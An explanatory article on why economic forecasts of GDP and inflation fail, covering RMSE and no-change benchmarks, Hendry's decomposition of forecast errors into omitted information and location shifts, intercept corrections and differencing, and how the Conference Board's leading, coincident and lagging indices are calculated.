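# Missing information in economic forecasting: why a few leading indicators can fail to track GDP and inflation

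## What a forecaster knows, and what counts as a failed forecast

Economic forecasting means estimating how an economy will develop over the coming months and years, above all how much it will produce and how fast its prices will rise. Governments use these forecasts to plan taxes and spending, and central banks consult them when setting interest rates. Many forecasts rely on a few published monthly indicators. These forecasts are often wrong, and economists disagree about why. The disagreement matters because a forecaster who lacked a useful series can look for it, but the search is a waste of time if the available data contain no more information about the future.

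### Output, prices and the wait for figures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. Nominal GDP values them at current prices. Real GDP adjusts for price changes, and forecasters who talk of growth nearly always mean growth in real GDP. Most countries publish GDP quarterly, and the UK also publishes a monthly figure. American statisticians quote growth as an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in that quarter at 4.3 percent on this basis, or about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself.

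Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. The usual measure is the consumer price index (CPI), which statistical offices publish monthly and which tracks what households pay for a broad basket of goods and services. American consumer prices rose 0.4 percent in October 2026, while analysts had expected 0.3 percent (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026). Forecasters more often use the change over twelve months, which is free of seasonal swings. It was 3.7 percent in September (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026).

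The second quarter of 2026 began on 1 April, but the Bureau's first growth figure for it, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), came out on 30 July. For those four months, anyone who needed to know how fast the American economy was growing had to infer it from other data, most obviously monthly indicators. Central banks do the same. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank's staff use statistical models for the first two quarters of a forecast because these tend to be more accurate at short range than models built on economic theory. For GDP they combine company surveys with official data, while for inflation they model the detailed components of the CPI, so the two forecasts use rather different data.

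A leading indicator, such as the number of building permits, tends to turn before the economy does. A coincident indicator, such as manufacturing and trade sales, moves with the economy. A lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, turns afterwards and mostly confirms what has happened. A purchasing managers' index (PMI) is a monthly number from a survey of company purchasing managers, and a reading of 50 means that reported rises and falls balance.

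Whether a miss counts against an indicator depends partly on what it was designed to predict. Filardo (1999), in *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?*, describes the main American composite of leading indicators as built mainly to predict when recessions begin and end. That is a narrower task than predicting GDP growth in a particular quarter, and a different one from predicting inflation.

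### What goes into a forecast

A forecaster's information set is all the data a forecast may use when it is made, defined by which series are included, how far back they go, and which published version is used. The version is easy to overlook. Someone forecasting on 31 July 2026 had a second-quarter growth figure of 1.5 percent, which the Bureau had raised to 2.2 percent by the autumn. A researcher who tests the July method on the 2.2 percent figure is using information that nobody had in July. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Learning from forecast errors*, which evaluates the Bank of England's forecasts. They re-estimate every rival model for each date using the data that existed on that date.

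The model class is the family of formulas that turns the information into a forecast. A linear regression gives each indicator a fixed weight. A neural network can let the weight of one indicator depend on the level of the others, which matters if changes in the economy are not proportional to their causes. Hendry (2003), in *Forecasting Pitfalls*, compares this to roadworks that close a lane, where moderate traffic gets through easily but slightly more causes a long jam. A linear regression fitted only to days with moderate traffic would not predict the jam.

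The information set (the data series a forecaster uses) and the model class (the type of formula applied to them) are separate choices. To find out which choice caused a miss, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

The forecast horizon is the time between the last available data and the period being forecast. Institutions count it differently. The Bank of England counts from the quarter of publication, so its February 2022 forecast for the first quarter of 2023 counts as four quarters ahead, although the last complete data were for the end of 2021, five quarters before the period being forecast. Errors generally grow with the horizon.

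In principle one can check whether a forecaster neglected something. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, describe the standard test, a regression of past forecast errors on variables that the forecaster could have known at the time:

error = γ + δ × (variable known when the forecast was made) + remainder

If δ differs reliably from zero, the variable could have predicted part of the error, and the forecaster did not make full use of it. No one can write down the whole information set, and Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that they have to restrict the test to a selection of variables. A forecaster who passes the test may therefore still have neglected information in variables that were not tested.

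### Measuring a miss

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Forecasters usually summarise many errors with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

The result is in the units of the variable, here percentage points. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

An RMSE means little without a benchmark, a forecast from a simple rule that any serious forecast should beat. The most common benchmark assumes no change, which for inflation means that the rate stays at its latest known value. Another uses the long-run average, though it does badly once that average has moved.

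The table gives five Bank of England forecasts of UK consumer price inflation, drawn from data published by Abiry and colleagues. Each forecast is for four quarters ahead by the Bank's count. The no-change forecast is the latest inflation rate known at the time. Outcomes are as published by November 2025.

| Forecast published | Quarter forecast | Bank's forecast (%) | No-change forecast (%) | Outcome (%) |
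|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Q1 2023 | 5.21 | 4.91 | 10.26 |
| May 2022 | Q2 2023 | 6.65 | 6.22 | 8.34 |
| August 2022 | Q3 2023 | 9.52 | 9.16 | 6.70 |
| November 2022 | Q4 2023 | 5.20 | 10.02 | 4.21 |
| February 2023 | Q1 2024 | 3.01 | 10.74 | 3.59 |

The Bank's errors are 5.05, 1.69, −2.82, −0.99 and 0.58. Their squares sum to 37.63 and average 7.53, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is 2.74 percentage points. The same calculation for the no-change forecast gives 4.98. The Bank's RMSE is 55 percent of that, so its forecasts appear much more accurate.

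But over the first three forecasts, the two methods are almost level, at 3.48 and 3.61. The Bank's whole advantage comes from the last two, when inflation was at or near its peak and the Bank rightly expected it to fall. Five forecasts from one turbulent episode are also weak evidence. Over 39 forecasts at this horizon between 2015 and 2025, Abiry and colleagues found that the no-change RMSE was 1.37 times the Bank's. That gap is smaller, but the larger sample makes it more reliable.

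A forecast's measured error also depends on which GDP figure it is compared with, since statisticians revise GDP for years. Fildes and Stekler describe two approaches. Stephen McNees used the latest revised data, on the ground that forecasters should predict what actually happened. Victor Zarnowitz used figures published 45 days after the quarter, because he thought forecasters should not have to guess later revisions. For one set of American forecasts from 1971 to 1976, the average absolute error in output growth was 1.86 percentage points against the data available in 1976 and 1.55 against the data available in 1985.

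### Imprecision, bias and missed turns

A forecast can be imprecise and still right on average. The squared RMSE equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. In the example above, the average error is 0.70, so bias accounts for 0.49 of the 7.53 and scatter for the rest. Some scatter is normal. Hendry notes that output per head in many developed countries has grown by about 2 percent a year over two centuries, with a standard deviation of about 3. Without a model, a forecaster would need a range from −4 to 8 percent to be almost sure of covering next year's figure. Models narrow this range modestly. *Random Matrix Theory and the Failure of Macro-economic Forecasts* (Ormerod and Mounfield, 2000) cites an average absolute error of 1.45 percent of GDP for the UK Treasury's one-year-ahead forecasts from 1971 to 1996, when the average absolute change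 was 2.10 percent.

Being wrong in the same direction for several periods is a different problem, because the forecaster could have corrected it by adding a constant to the forecasts. The econometricians Jennifer Castle and David Hendry give an example in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK government's official forecaster, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its old rate, but growth kept falling short. Replacing the old trend with one estimated from very recent data would have cut the RMSE from 3.63 to 1.21 without any additional indicator.

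A forecaster can have a low RMSE and still miss turning points, the moments when growth gives way to recession or the reverse. Someone who predicts steady growth every quarter will have small errors through a long expansion but will miss the recession that ends it, which is the event users most wanted to hear about. Fildes and Stekler therefore suggest counting how many turns forecasters predicted, how many they missed, and how many predicted turns never came. The American record up to the late 1990s is poor. Ormerod and Mounfield, drawing on Fildes and Stekler's survey, report that forecasters had generally not predicted recessions before they started, and did not recognise those that followed the output peaks of 1974 and 1981 even while they were under way.

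Not all of this is forecast failure in the technical sense, which is a marked and systematic worsening of forecasts compared with how well the model fitted past data. Castle and Hendry measure the worsening in standard errors, which estimate the model's usual inaccuracy. In their example, a simple model of UK GDP is fitted to 2017–19 and used to forecast 2020, with a band meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. The fall in output during the first lockdown was far larger than the width of the band. That was forecast failure, but hardly the forecaster's fault. Castle and Hendry call forecasts "bad" only if they stay poor after the change has become visible. On that test, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) finds the Bank partly to blame, because unpredictable shocks explain only some of its errors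 and it was slow to react to a run of errors with the same sign.

### Rival explanations of a bad forecast

Economists who have tried to explain such misses give four main answers.

- The forecaster used the wrong indicators, which is how Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, account for their own model's failure to foresee the sharp American downturn of autumn 1990.
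- The economy changed, as Michael Clements and David Hendry argue, typically through a location shift, a sudden move in the average level around which a variable fluctuates, while the model went on forecasting the old level.
- The model class was unsuitable, a view associated with advocates of nonlinear methods such as Qi (2001), in *Predicting US recessions with leading indicators via neural network models*, because a formula with fixed weights cannot follow an economy that behaves differently in a slump than in a boom.
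- The data contain too little information for anyone, as Ormerod and Mounfield conclude from the past growth rates of 17 economies, so that no theory or technique could improve growth forecasts by much.

These answers can be tested because they imply different results. If the indicators were at fault, some other series available at the time should have indicated the right direction. It should also have done so in earlier downturns, since among dozens of candidates one will always seem in hindsight to have predicted the outcome. If the economy shifted, the errors should begin abruptly and have the same sign, and updating the model quickly should shrink them without any new series. If the model class was unsuitable, a different formula should forecast better from the same data. If Ormerod and Mounfield are right, no method should beat a simple benchmark by much for long.

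A single forecast error can have several causes. UK inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's staff later estimated what it would have forecast had it known about some of the later shocks. They attribute about half of the error at the peak to the rise in energy prices, and most of the rest to other global factors. Forecasters in mid-2021 could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine the following February. But those shocks do not fully account for how long inflation then stayed high. The Bank suspects that feedback from wages to prices also played a part, and possibly a lasting change in how firms set both.

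## What theory says about leaving information out

No forecaster has all the relevant information. A missing series is not enough to explain why a forecast failed, because it was usually also missing in the years when the forecasts were good. David Hendry has developed a theory of forecast failure since the early 1990s, much of it with Michael Clements. He concludes that an omission on its own only makes forecasts less precise, and that something must also change for them to go badly wrong. He later qualified this, adding that what looks like a change in the economy can depend on what the forecaster left out.

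### Predictability depends on the information

Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, calls a variable unpredictable from an information set if conditioning on that set leaves its distribution unchanged. The distribution is the range of values the variable can take, with their probabilities. Conditioning means working out those probabilities again in the light of the information. With ν for the variable and I for the information set, the definition is:

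D(ν | I) = D(ν)

A fair die is unpredictable from its earlier throws, because knowing them leaves the probability of each face at one in six. We can still know a good deal about an unpredictable variable. For example, the die will average about 3.5 over many throws and will never show a 7.

A variable that is unpredictable from a small set of data can be predictable from a larger one. Predictability also depends on how one expresses the variable. Changes in share prices, for example, may be unpredictable even though yesterday's price is a good guide to today's (Hendry, 2008, *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*).

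Predictability is a property of the variable and the information, but forecasts are made by people, who may have the right data and still not know how those data relate to the outcome.

### Why a smaller information set costs precision

Suppose that next quarter's outcome y has two parts:

y = f(I) + ν

Here f(I) is the part that complete information, I, would determine, and ν is a remainder that averages zero and cannot be predicted from I. The forecaster has only J, a smaller set contained in I. Hendry's argument is as follows, where E stands for an average.

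1. Since ν averages zero given everything in I, it also averages zero given J.
2. The best forecast from J is therefore the average of f(I) over all the situations consistent with J. Call this g(J), so that g(J) = E[y | J] = E[f(I) | J].
3. The forecast error is e = y − g(J) = ν + [f(I) − g(J)].
4. The term in square brackets averages zero given J, because g(J) is by construction the average of f(I). The forecast is right on average.
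5. Since ν is uncorrelated with the term in brackets, the variances add up: Var(e) = Var(ν) + Var[f(I) − g(J)]. This is at least as large as Var(ν), so the forecast is usually less precise.

A numerical example makes this concrete. Let y be next quarter's growth in percent, x an indicator that the forecaster follows, and z another that the forecaster may or may not follow:

y next quarter = 2 + 0.5x + z + noise

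The terms x, z and noise are independent and average zero. The variance of x is 4, so 0.5x has a variance of 1. The noise and z also each have a variance of 1.

| Information used | Forecast | Error variance | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 2 + 0.5x + z | 1 | 1.00 |
| x only | 2 + 0.5x | 2 | 1.41 |
| neither | 2 | 3 | 1.73 |

A forecaster who uses only x doesn't need to know that z exists. A regression of past growth on x will give roughly the right constant and weight, and the forecaster can correctly estimate an RMSE of about 1.41 from its past errors. If z tended to be high whenever x was high, the regression would give x a weight above 0.5. That weight would mislead a government that wanted to know the effect of changing x, but the forecasts would still be right on average while the pattern lasted.

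The argument assumes that the forecaster knows g, the average relation between the available data and the outcome, as it will be in the quarter being forecast, but not f, the full workings of the economy.

### Six parts of a forecast error

Hendry splits the error of a forecast one period ahead into six parts. He starts with the outcome and moves to the forecast through a series of imaginary forecasts, each made under slightly worse conditions than the last, and records the difference at each step. Adding the six differences cancels the intermediate forecasts and leaves the whole error.

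Suppose the average of z has just fallen from 0 to −3, and this quarter x is 2, z is −3.5 and the noise is 0.4. Growth is then 2 + 1 − 3.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 percent. The forecaster uses only x, which was first published as 1.6 instead of 2, and has estimated the constant at 2.1 instead of 2. The forecast is 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9 percent, so the error is −3.0 percentage points.

| Part of the error | What it compares | Size here |
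|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Outcome (−0.1) with the best forecast from complete information (−0.5) | 0.4 |
| Incomplete information | Best forecast from complete information (−0.5) with the best forecast from x, given the new average of z (0) | −0.5 |
| Induced change | Best forecast from x given the new average of z (0) with the best forecast from x given the old one (3) | −3.0 |
| Approximation | Best forecast from x given the old average of z (3) with the forecaster's type of formula (3) | 0 |
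| Measurement | Formula applied to the true x (3) with the formula applied to the published x (2.8) | 0.2 |
| Estimation | Formula with the ideal coefficients (2.8) with the formula as estimated (2.9) | −0.1 |

No forecaster can reduce the innovation, because it is unpredictable even with complete information. The approximation error is zero here because the true relation is a straight line and the forecaster uses a straight line. It would not be zero if the relation were curved or the model ignored delayed effects.

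In Hendry's calculation for a stable regression, estimating each coefficient adds only about 1/T of the ordinary error variance, where T is the number of past observations. With 40 quarters of data, adding z to the example would add about 0.025 to the variance through estimation error and remove 1. Estimation error matters more for methods that use dozens or hundreds of series, many of them nearly irrelevant.

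Incomplete information contributes −0.5 in this quarter and might contribute 0.8 in another. Over many quarters, its contribution averages zero. Information was also incomplete in the past, so the RMSE of 1.41 that the forecaster expected already includes this effect. Hendry therefore concludes that a lack of information does not by itself explain forecast failure.

That conclusion follows partly from defining failure as a worsening. A forecaster who has always had an RMSE of 1.41 when 1 was attainable has never "failed" in this sense, although one who followed z would have served users better. Searching for better indicators can therefore still be worthwhile, but Hendry's result means that a sudden run of large errors needs an explanation beyond the omission itself. In his breakdown, the most likely one is the induced change.

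### Why shifts in the average do most damage

Some changes in the economy damage a forecast much less than others. Suppose x loses all its influence, so its true weight drops from 0.5 to 0, but the forecaster goes on using 0.5. Since x averages zero, the mistaken weight makes the forecast too high in some quarters and too low in others, and the RMSE rises only from 1.41 to 1.73. By contrast, a fall of 3 in the average of y raises the RMSE to 3.32, and the forecast is then too high in nearly every quarter.

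The result surprised Hendry, who recalls in an interview, Ericsson (2016), *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, that he noticed it while giving a seminar. In his equations, a change in a slope was multiplied by the distance of the data from their usual average, so the change had no effect if the data were at that average when the forecast was made. The result depends on the averages not changing. If x averaged 6 instead of zero, the loss of its influence would lower average growth by 3, and the change in the slope would amount to a location shift.

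Many econometric models make the forecast errors from location shifts worse because they include a long-run relation, such as the usual ratio of spending to income, and predict a return to it. In the same interview, Hendry describes what happened to the UK Treasury's forecasts after the Building Societies Act of 1986 made credit easier to get. Consumers borrowed heavily and spent more than their incomes for about three years. The models treated this excess as temporary, so they predicted a fall in spending when it was rising. As long as a model keeps the old ratio, new data further from that ratio make it wrongly predict a larger correction.

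A single very large forecast error does not necessarily mean that the underlying distribution has shifted. In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon distinguish three kinds of unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary chance variation, as with dice. Instance unpredictability is a rare extreme result from an unchanged distribution. Extrinsic unpredictability comes from an unexpected shift in the distribution itself.

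A forecaster who has seen only one extreme result can't tell whether it is a rare event or the start of a location shift, but later results help. For any distribution with a fixed mean and variance, the chance of a result ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. After a location shift, results that would have been extreme under the old distribution occur one after another.

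### When the missing variable is the one that moves

The induced change of −3.0 in the table came from a fall in the average of z, while the equation for growth stayed the same. A forecaster who followed both x and z would have seen z drop, lowered the forecast, and still had an RMSE of 1. A forecaster who followed only x would have forecast growth 3 points too high on average. The average squared error is then 3² + 2 = 11, which gives the RMSE of 3.32.

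This forecaster lacked a relevant series, and it is equally true that the forecaster's model had a location shift. Hendry (2011), in an earlier version of the paper with Mizon, makes the general point that the relation between the outcome and complete information can stay constant while the relation between the outcome and the forecaster's information changes. Leaving out information may then harm the forecast far more than some loss of precision would.

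Clements and Hendry had left a puzzle open in 2005. They had a proof that forecasts from limited information are right on average, yet it seems obvious that not knowing what causes a shift can ruin a forecast. Hendry and Mizon resolved the puzzle by finding a hidden assumption in the proof. It takes averages over the distribution that held when the forecast was made, but the outcome comes from the distribution that holds afterwards. The proof is correct if the two distributions are the same, but if the mean has shifted in between, the forecast is not guaranteed to be right on average.

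Suppose instead that z behaves as usual but the constant in the equation falls from 2 to −1, perhaps because productivity has slowed for reasons that no available series reflects. The forecaster who follows both indicators now also forecasts 3 points too high on average, with an RMSE of √(9 + 1) = 3.16.

| What changes | RMSE using x only | RMSE using x and z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 | 1.00 |
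| Average of z falls to −3 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| Constant falls to −1 | 3.32 | 3.16 |

In the last two rows, the forecaster who follows only x has the same distribution of errors, with the same average and RMSE. Those errors alone cannot show whether another indicator would have helped. To find out, a researcher has to identify z, estimate its effect from data that end before the failure, and check whether that estimate would have predicted the new outcomes.

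Hendry did something close to this for British holdings of M1, a narrow measure of money that consists mainly of cash and chequing accounts. After legislation in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on chequing accounts, M1 grew faster than ever before. One model measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate available elsewhere. Over the 20 quarters from mid-1984 to mid-1989, hardly any outcomes fell within its error bands, and it predicted a large fall in M1 during the record rise.

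A second model used the gap between the outside interest rate and the rate paid on the accounts. Its forecasts were good, with an average error of 0.9 percent and a standard deviation of 1.19 percent. So people's response to the cost of holding money had not changed much. The first model failed because it left out the rate on the accounts, which the new law had raised from zero to an average of about 7.5 percent.

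But the second model used interest rates from the same quarter it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have had. When Hendry put it into a larger system that also had to forecast the interest-rate gap, the system missed the shift in the gap, so adding the right variable had moved the failure to a different equation.

### Knowing the cause too late

The timing of z decides whether it is any use. In the example so far, this quarter's z affects next quarter's growth, so a forecaster can observe it first. Suppose instead that z acts within the same quarter:

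y next quarter = 2 + 0.5x + (z next quarter) + noise

If z is independent from one quarter to the next, its past values contain no information about its next one, so a forecaster who has followed z for decades does no better than one who has never observed it. Both have an RMSE of 1.41 in normal times and 3.32 in the quarter when the average of z falls.

Knowing about z does help afterwards, because the forecaster can use its latest value, by then near −3, as a guess for the next one. That guess has its own error, so the variance is 3 and the RMSE is 1.73, well below the 3.32 of a forecaster who still ignores z.

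Hendry's main illustration is the oil crisis of the mid-1970s. A model of inflation without oil prices was bound to miss the inflation that followed, but a model with them would have missed it too, unless the forecaster had also predicted the jump in oil prices. Hendry and Mizon add that changes in oil prices are at least as hard to forecast as changes in inflation. One could try to forecast oil prices with a model of oil supply, but then something in that model would have to jump unexpectedly. Forecasters faced the same difficulty with the energy prices behind the inflation of 2021–23.

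The two kinds of model do differ after the event. The one with oil prices fits the 1970s well because it includes the cause of the inflation. The one without them fits badly, and re-estimating it distorts its other coefficients because the usual estimation method gives the most weight to the largest errors. When a study adds a variable after a forecast failure and reports a better fit, the variable may well have caused the failure, but including it might not have helped anyone predict the failure at the time.

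Sometimes the cause of a forecast's failure does not yet exist when the forecast is made. In late 1967 Hendry, then a doctoral student, forecast British consumer spending for the first two quarters of 1968. As he tells Ericsson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer then threatened to raise the sales tax unless people spent less. People instead spent more, especially on durable goods, before the tax could rise. The Chancellor raised it in the next quarter, and spending fell. Hendry's forecasts failed badly, and no data series available in 1967 contained the threat or the response to it.

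Hendry and Mizon leave open the possibility of foreseeing shifts, since shifts have causes and some causes leave traces beforehand. They distinguish the data that explain a variable in normal times from the data that would reveal an approaching shift. For example, incomes, prices and interest rates normally explain money holdings, while planned legislation or new financial products might signal a shift. A forecaster can have excellent data for normal times but none that would reveal a coming shift.

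### Adjusting after a shift

A forecaster who did not foresee a shift can still avoid repeating the error. Hendry proposes three ways to do this, none of which requires new data series.

An intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If growth came in 3 points below the forecast last quarter, the forecaster takes 3 points off the next one. Economists made such adjustments, which they called add factors, long before there was a theory of them. Ericsson recalls that Hendry criticised them at a workshop in 1985, asking why anyone would adjust the forecasts of a good model. Hendry later came to value them through his work with Clements on their effect after a location shift.

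Differencing means forecasting the change in a variable from its latest outcome, instead of forecasting its level. In the example, the forecaster would take last quarter's growth and add 0.5 times the latest change in x. The old constant drops out of the calculation, so its error no longer affects the forecast. For an equation this simple, the result is identical to an intercept correction.

Rapid updating re-estimates the average from recent data only, because using all the data makes the estimate adjust too slowly after a shift. With 40 quarters before a shift of −3 and 4 quarters after it, the average over all the data would have moved by only about 0.27.

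All three increase the variance of the forecast error. Last quarter's error contains both the shift and chance variation, and an intercept correction carries both into the next forecast. In the example, this doubles the error variance of the forecast from x, from 2 to 4. The table shows the RMSE of this forecast around the fall in z with no adjustment, with an intercept correction, and with a constant re-estimated from the last four quarters.

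| Quarter | No adjustment | Last error added | Constant from last four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Shift occurs | 3.32 | 3.61 | 3.39 |
| 1 quarter later | 3.32 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 2 quarters later | 3.32 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 3 quarters later | 3.32 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 quarters later | 3.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 |

The intercept correction adjusts immediately after a shift, but its forecasts stay noisy. The four-quarter constant takes longer to adjust and then forecasts better. Neither helps in the quarter of the shift, and both make forecasts worse before it. After a shift, the intercept correction improves the next forecast only if the square of the shift exceeds the normal error variance, which here means a shift of more than 1.41.

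It would be best to adjust only after a shift, but a forecaster has to recognise one first. If the errors follow the normal distribution, a miss of 3 points in either direction will occur by chance in about one quarter out of thirty. Bad data can also cause a miss. If growth seemed low only because the first published figure was wrong, an intercept correction builds that mistake into the next forecast. Hendry shows that the proper correction for a measurement error has the opposite sign to the correction for a shift, which he thinks may explain why such adjustments have often performed badly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023) report in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* that their statistical procedure can detect shifts in a variable's average caused by changes elsewhere in the model, but that the forecasts still fail unless the forecaster also revises the model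 in the right place.

Real data show both the benefit and the drawback of differencing. Hendry and Mizon forecast the annual change in Japanese exports month by month from July 2008 to June 2011, a period that included a collapse of more than 70 percent. They compared a simple model based on past values with a differenced version of it. Before the collapse, the differenced version had a standard error almost twice as large, 0.076 against 0.039 on a logarithmic scale. During the collapse and recovery, its RMSE was lower, at 0.098 against 0.124, though it overshot at the turning points.

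For British money holdings, the crudest adaptive forecast repeated the last quarter's growth. According to Hendry, it was almost exactly right on average, but the standard deviation of its errors was 2.25 percent, nearly double the 1.19 percent of the model with the correct interest rate. Averaging the last four quarters' growth reduced the RMSE to 1.8 percent. Differencing the model with the wrong interest rate also removed its systematic errors. But when Hendry applied a correction based on recent growth to the model with the correct rate, the forecasts got worse, because the model already included the faster growth and the correction added it again.

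The forecast horizon also matters. In his interview with Ericsson, Hendry cites a comparison of the Norwegian central bank's large model with simple adaptive rules. The rules often forecast better than the model four quarters ahead but worse twelve quarters ahead. Such crude rules can outperform the model because the latest growth figure reflects everything that affected the economy, including causes no one has identified. A good forecasting record after adjustment is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model is right, since the same model may forecast badly without the adjustment.

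*SynForecast* (2026) isolates the effect of the forecasting method by simulating pairs of monthly series that are identical until one of them undergoes a large level shift. A rule that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier was unaffected unless the shift fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was strongly affected by shifts within those months and hardly at all by earlier ones. Exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history, was far less affected than either by a shift six months before the forecast. How well a method handles a shift therefore depends on how quickly it lets new data replace old, rather than on how complex it is.

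To do better in the quarter of the shift, a forecaster needs data that move beforehand. Hendry and Mizon list leading indicators, surveys, internet searches and prediction markets as candidates, but warn that none of them is certain to help in a particular case. Hendry is more sceptical about composite leading indices. If an indicator has tended to move ahead of output but has no causal link to it, there is little reason for both to shift together, and the index may stop being useful just when the forecaster needs it. An index whose components have a causal link to output has a better chance of remaining useful.

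## How leading, coincident and lagging indices are built

Judging whether a leading index will keep working after a shift requires knowing what is in it. The Conference Board, a business research organisation in New York, publishes the best-known leading, coincident and lagging indices for the United States. Each is a composite index, a single number that averages the standardised changes of several monthly series.

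The three-way classification goes back to Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), who in 1938 listed series that had tended to start rising before business revived. The NBER is a private research group whose committee still sets the official dates of American recessions. Burns and Mitchell defined a business cycle as an expansion and then a contraction in many activities at about the same time, which is a reason to average several series instead of relying on one. According to the Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001), the US Department of Commerce began publishing composite indices in the late 1960s and transferred them to the Conference Board in 1995.

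### The components

The leading index has ten components. The list below comes from the handbook and includes the changes the Conference Board made in 2012, as set out in its *Calculating the Composite Indexes*.

| Leading component | Why it tends to turn early |
|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | Employers usually change hours before they hire or dismiss people |
| New claims for unemployment insurance (inverted) | Layoffs respond to business conditions sooner than total employment does |
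| Manufacturers' new orders for consumer goods and materials | Orders come before production |
| Manufacturers' new orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft | Firms order equipment before anyone builds it |
| New orders index from the Institute for Supply Management's survey | Purchasing managers report orders before the goods are made |
| Building permits for new private homes | Builders need a permit before they can start |
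| Share prices (S&P 500) | Investors react to what they expect of the economy and to interest rates |
| Leading Credit Index, a measure of financial conditions | Credit tends to tighten before spending falls |
| Ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, an overnight rate between banks | Short-term rates above long-term ones usually mean tight monetary policy |
| Consumers' expectations of business and economic conditions | Households that expect bad times may put off spending |

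Several of these have the kind of causal link to output that Hendry asks for. For example, builders need a permit before they can start a house, and building the house adds to GDP. The link is weaker for share prices and consumer expectations, since both can fall for reasons that never affect production.

The four components of the coincident index are the number of employees on nonfarm payrolls, personal income excluding government transfers, industrial production, and manufacturing and trade sales. They move with output because firms employ people to produce things, and people earn most of this income by producing them. GDP is not included because the Conference Board requires prompt publication, and no quarterly series meets that standard.

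The lagging index has seven components, which the revisions of 2005 and 2012 left unchanged.

| Lagging component | Why it tends to turn late |
|---|---|
| Average duration of unemployment (inverted) | It rises fastest after a recession has begun, when firms are hiring few people |
| Inventories relative to sales | Unsold goods pile up once sales fall short of plans |
| Change in labour cost per unit of output in manufacturing | In a recession, output falls faster than labour costs |
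| Average prime rate charged by banks | Banks tend to change it after business activity has changed |
| Commercial and industrial loans | Firms borrow during a recession to replace lost cash flow |
| Consumer instalment credit relative to income | Households wait for their incomes to recover before borrowing more |
| Change in consumer prices for services | Firms are slow to recognise a change in demand and to adjust their prices |

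Services prices and unit labour costs, the two components closest to inflation, are both in the lagging index. The Conference Board describes the lagging series in general as costs to businesses or consumers. Despite their name, these series are useful in forecasting, because costs that rise quickly late in an expansion can reduce profits and spending. The ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index falls when costs rise faster than activity, and it turned down 8 to 11 months before the business-cycle peaks between 1970 and 1990.

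The leading index has no component that measures consumer prices. From 1938 until 1996, though, every official list included some measure of wholesale or materials prices, most recently the change in the prices of crude materials other than food and feeds. The Conference Board dropped that series because it had gone up and down too often since the early 1980s and given false signals. It had been included to help predict turns in business activity, not the CPI.

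Prices still affect the leading index indirectly. Statisticians adjust the two manufacturers' orders series for inflation, and the ten-year Treasury yield partly reflects the inflation investors expect. But one cannot extract an inflation forecast from the index, because a rise in expected inflation that pushes up the ten-year yield raises the index in the same way as a cut in the overnight rate.

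### The calculation

The Conference Board calculates each index in six steps.

1. Find the monthly change in each component. For most series, this is a symmetric percentage change, 200 × (this month − last month) / (this month + last month).
2. Multiply each change by a standardisation factor, which is smaller for more volatile series. The factor is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the component's past changes, rescaled so that all the factors add up to 1.
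3. Add up the results. The sum is the index's growth for the month before any adjustment for trend.
4. Add a constant so that the index has the same average growth as the coincident index.
5. Cumulate the monthly growth rates into a level, starting from 100 in January 1959.
6. Rescale the whole series so that it averages 100 in 2016.

In ordinary percentages, a series that goes from 100 to 125 and back rises by 25 percent and then falls by 20 percent, although it ends where it began. With the symmetric formula, the rise and the fall are both 22.2 percent.

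Standardisation matters more. It lets statisticians average series whose movements differ widely in size, as the NBER's *Technical Notes on Amplitude-Adjusted General Indexes, Adjusted Rates of Change* explain. Statisticians can instead count how many series rose, regardless of by how much, as in a diffusion index. Moore (1961), in *An Amplitude Adjustment for the Leading Indicators*, proposed a way to include the size of the changes again.

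Interest-rate spreads are an exception to step 1, because the Conference Board uses their level instead of their change. Here is one month of an invented index with three components.

| Component | Last month | This month | Figure used | Standard deviation | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 40.1 | 39.9 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 0.6250 | −0.3125 |
| Building permits (thousands) | 98 | 102 | 4.00 | 5.0 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
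| Interest-rate spread (points) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.3125 | 0.1625 |

Dividing 1 by each standard deviation gives 2, 0.2 and 1. Dividing each of these by their sum, 3.2, gives the factors in the table.

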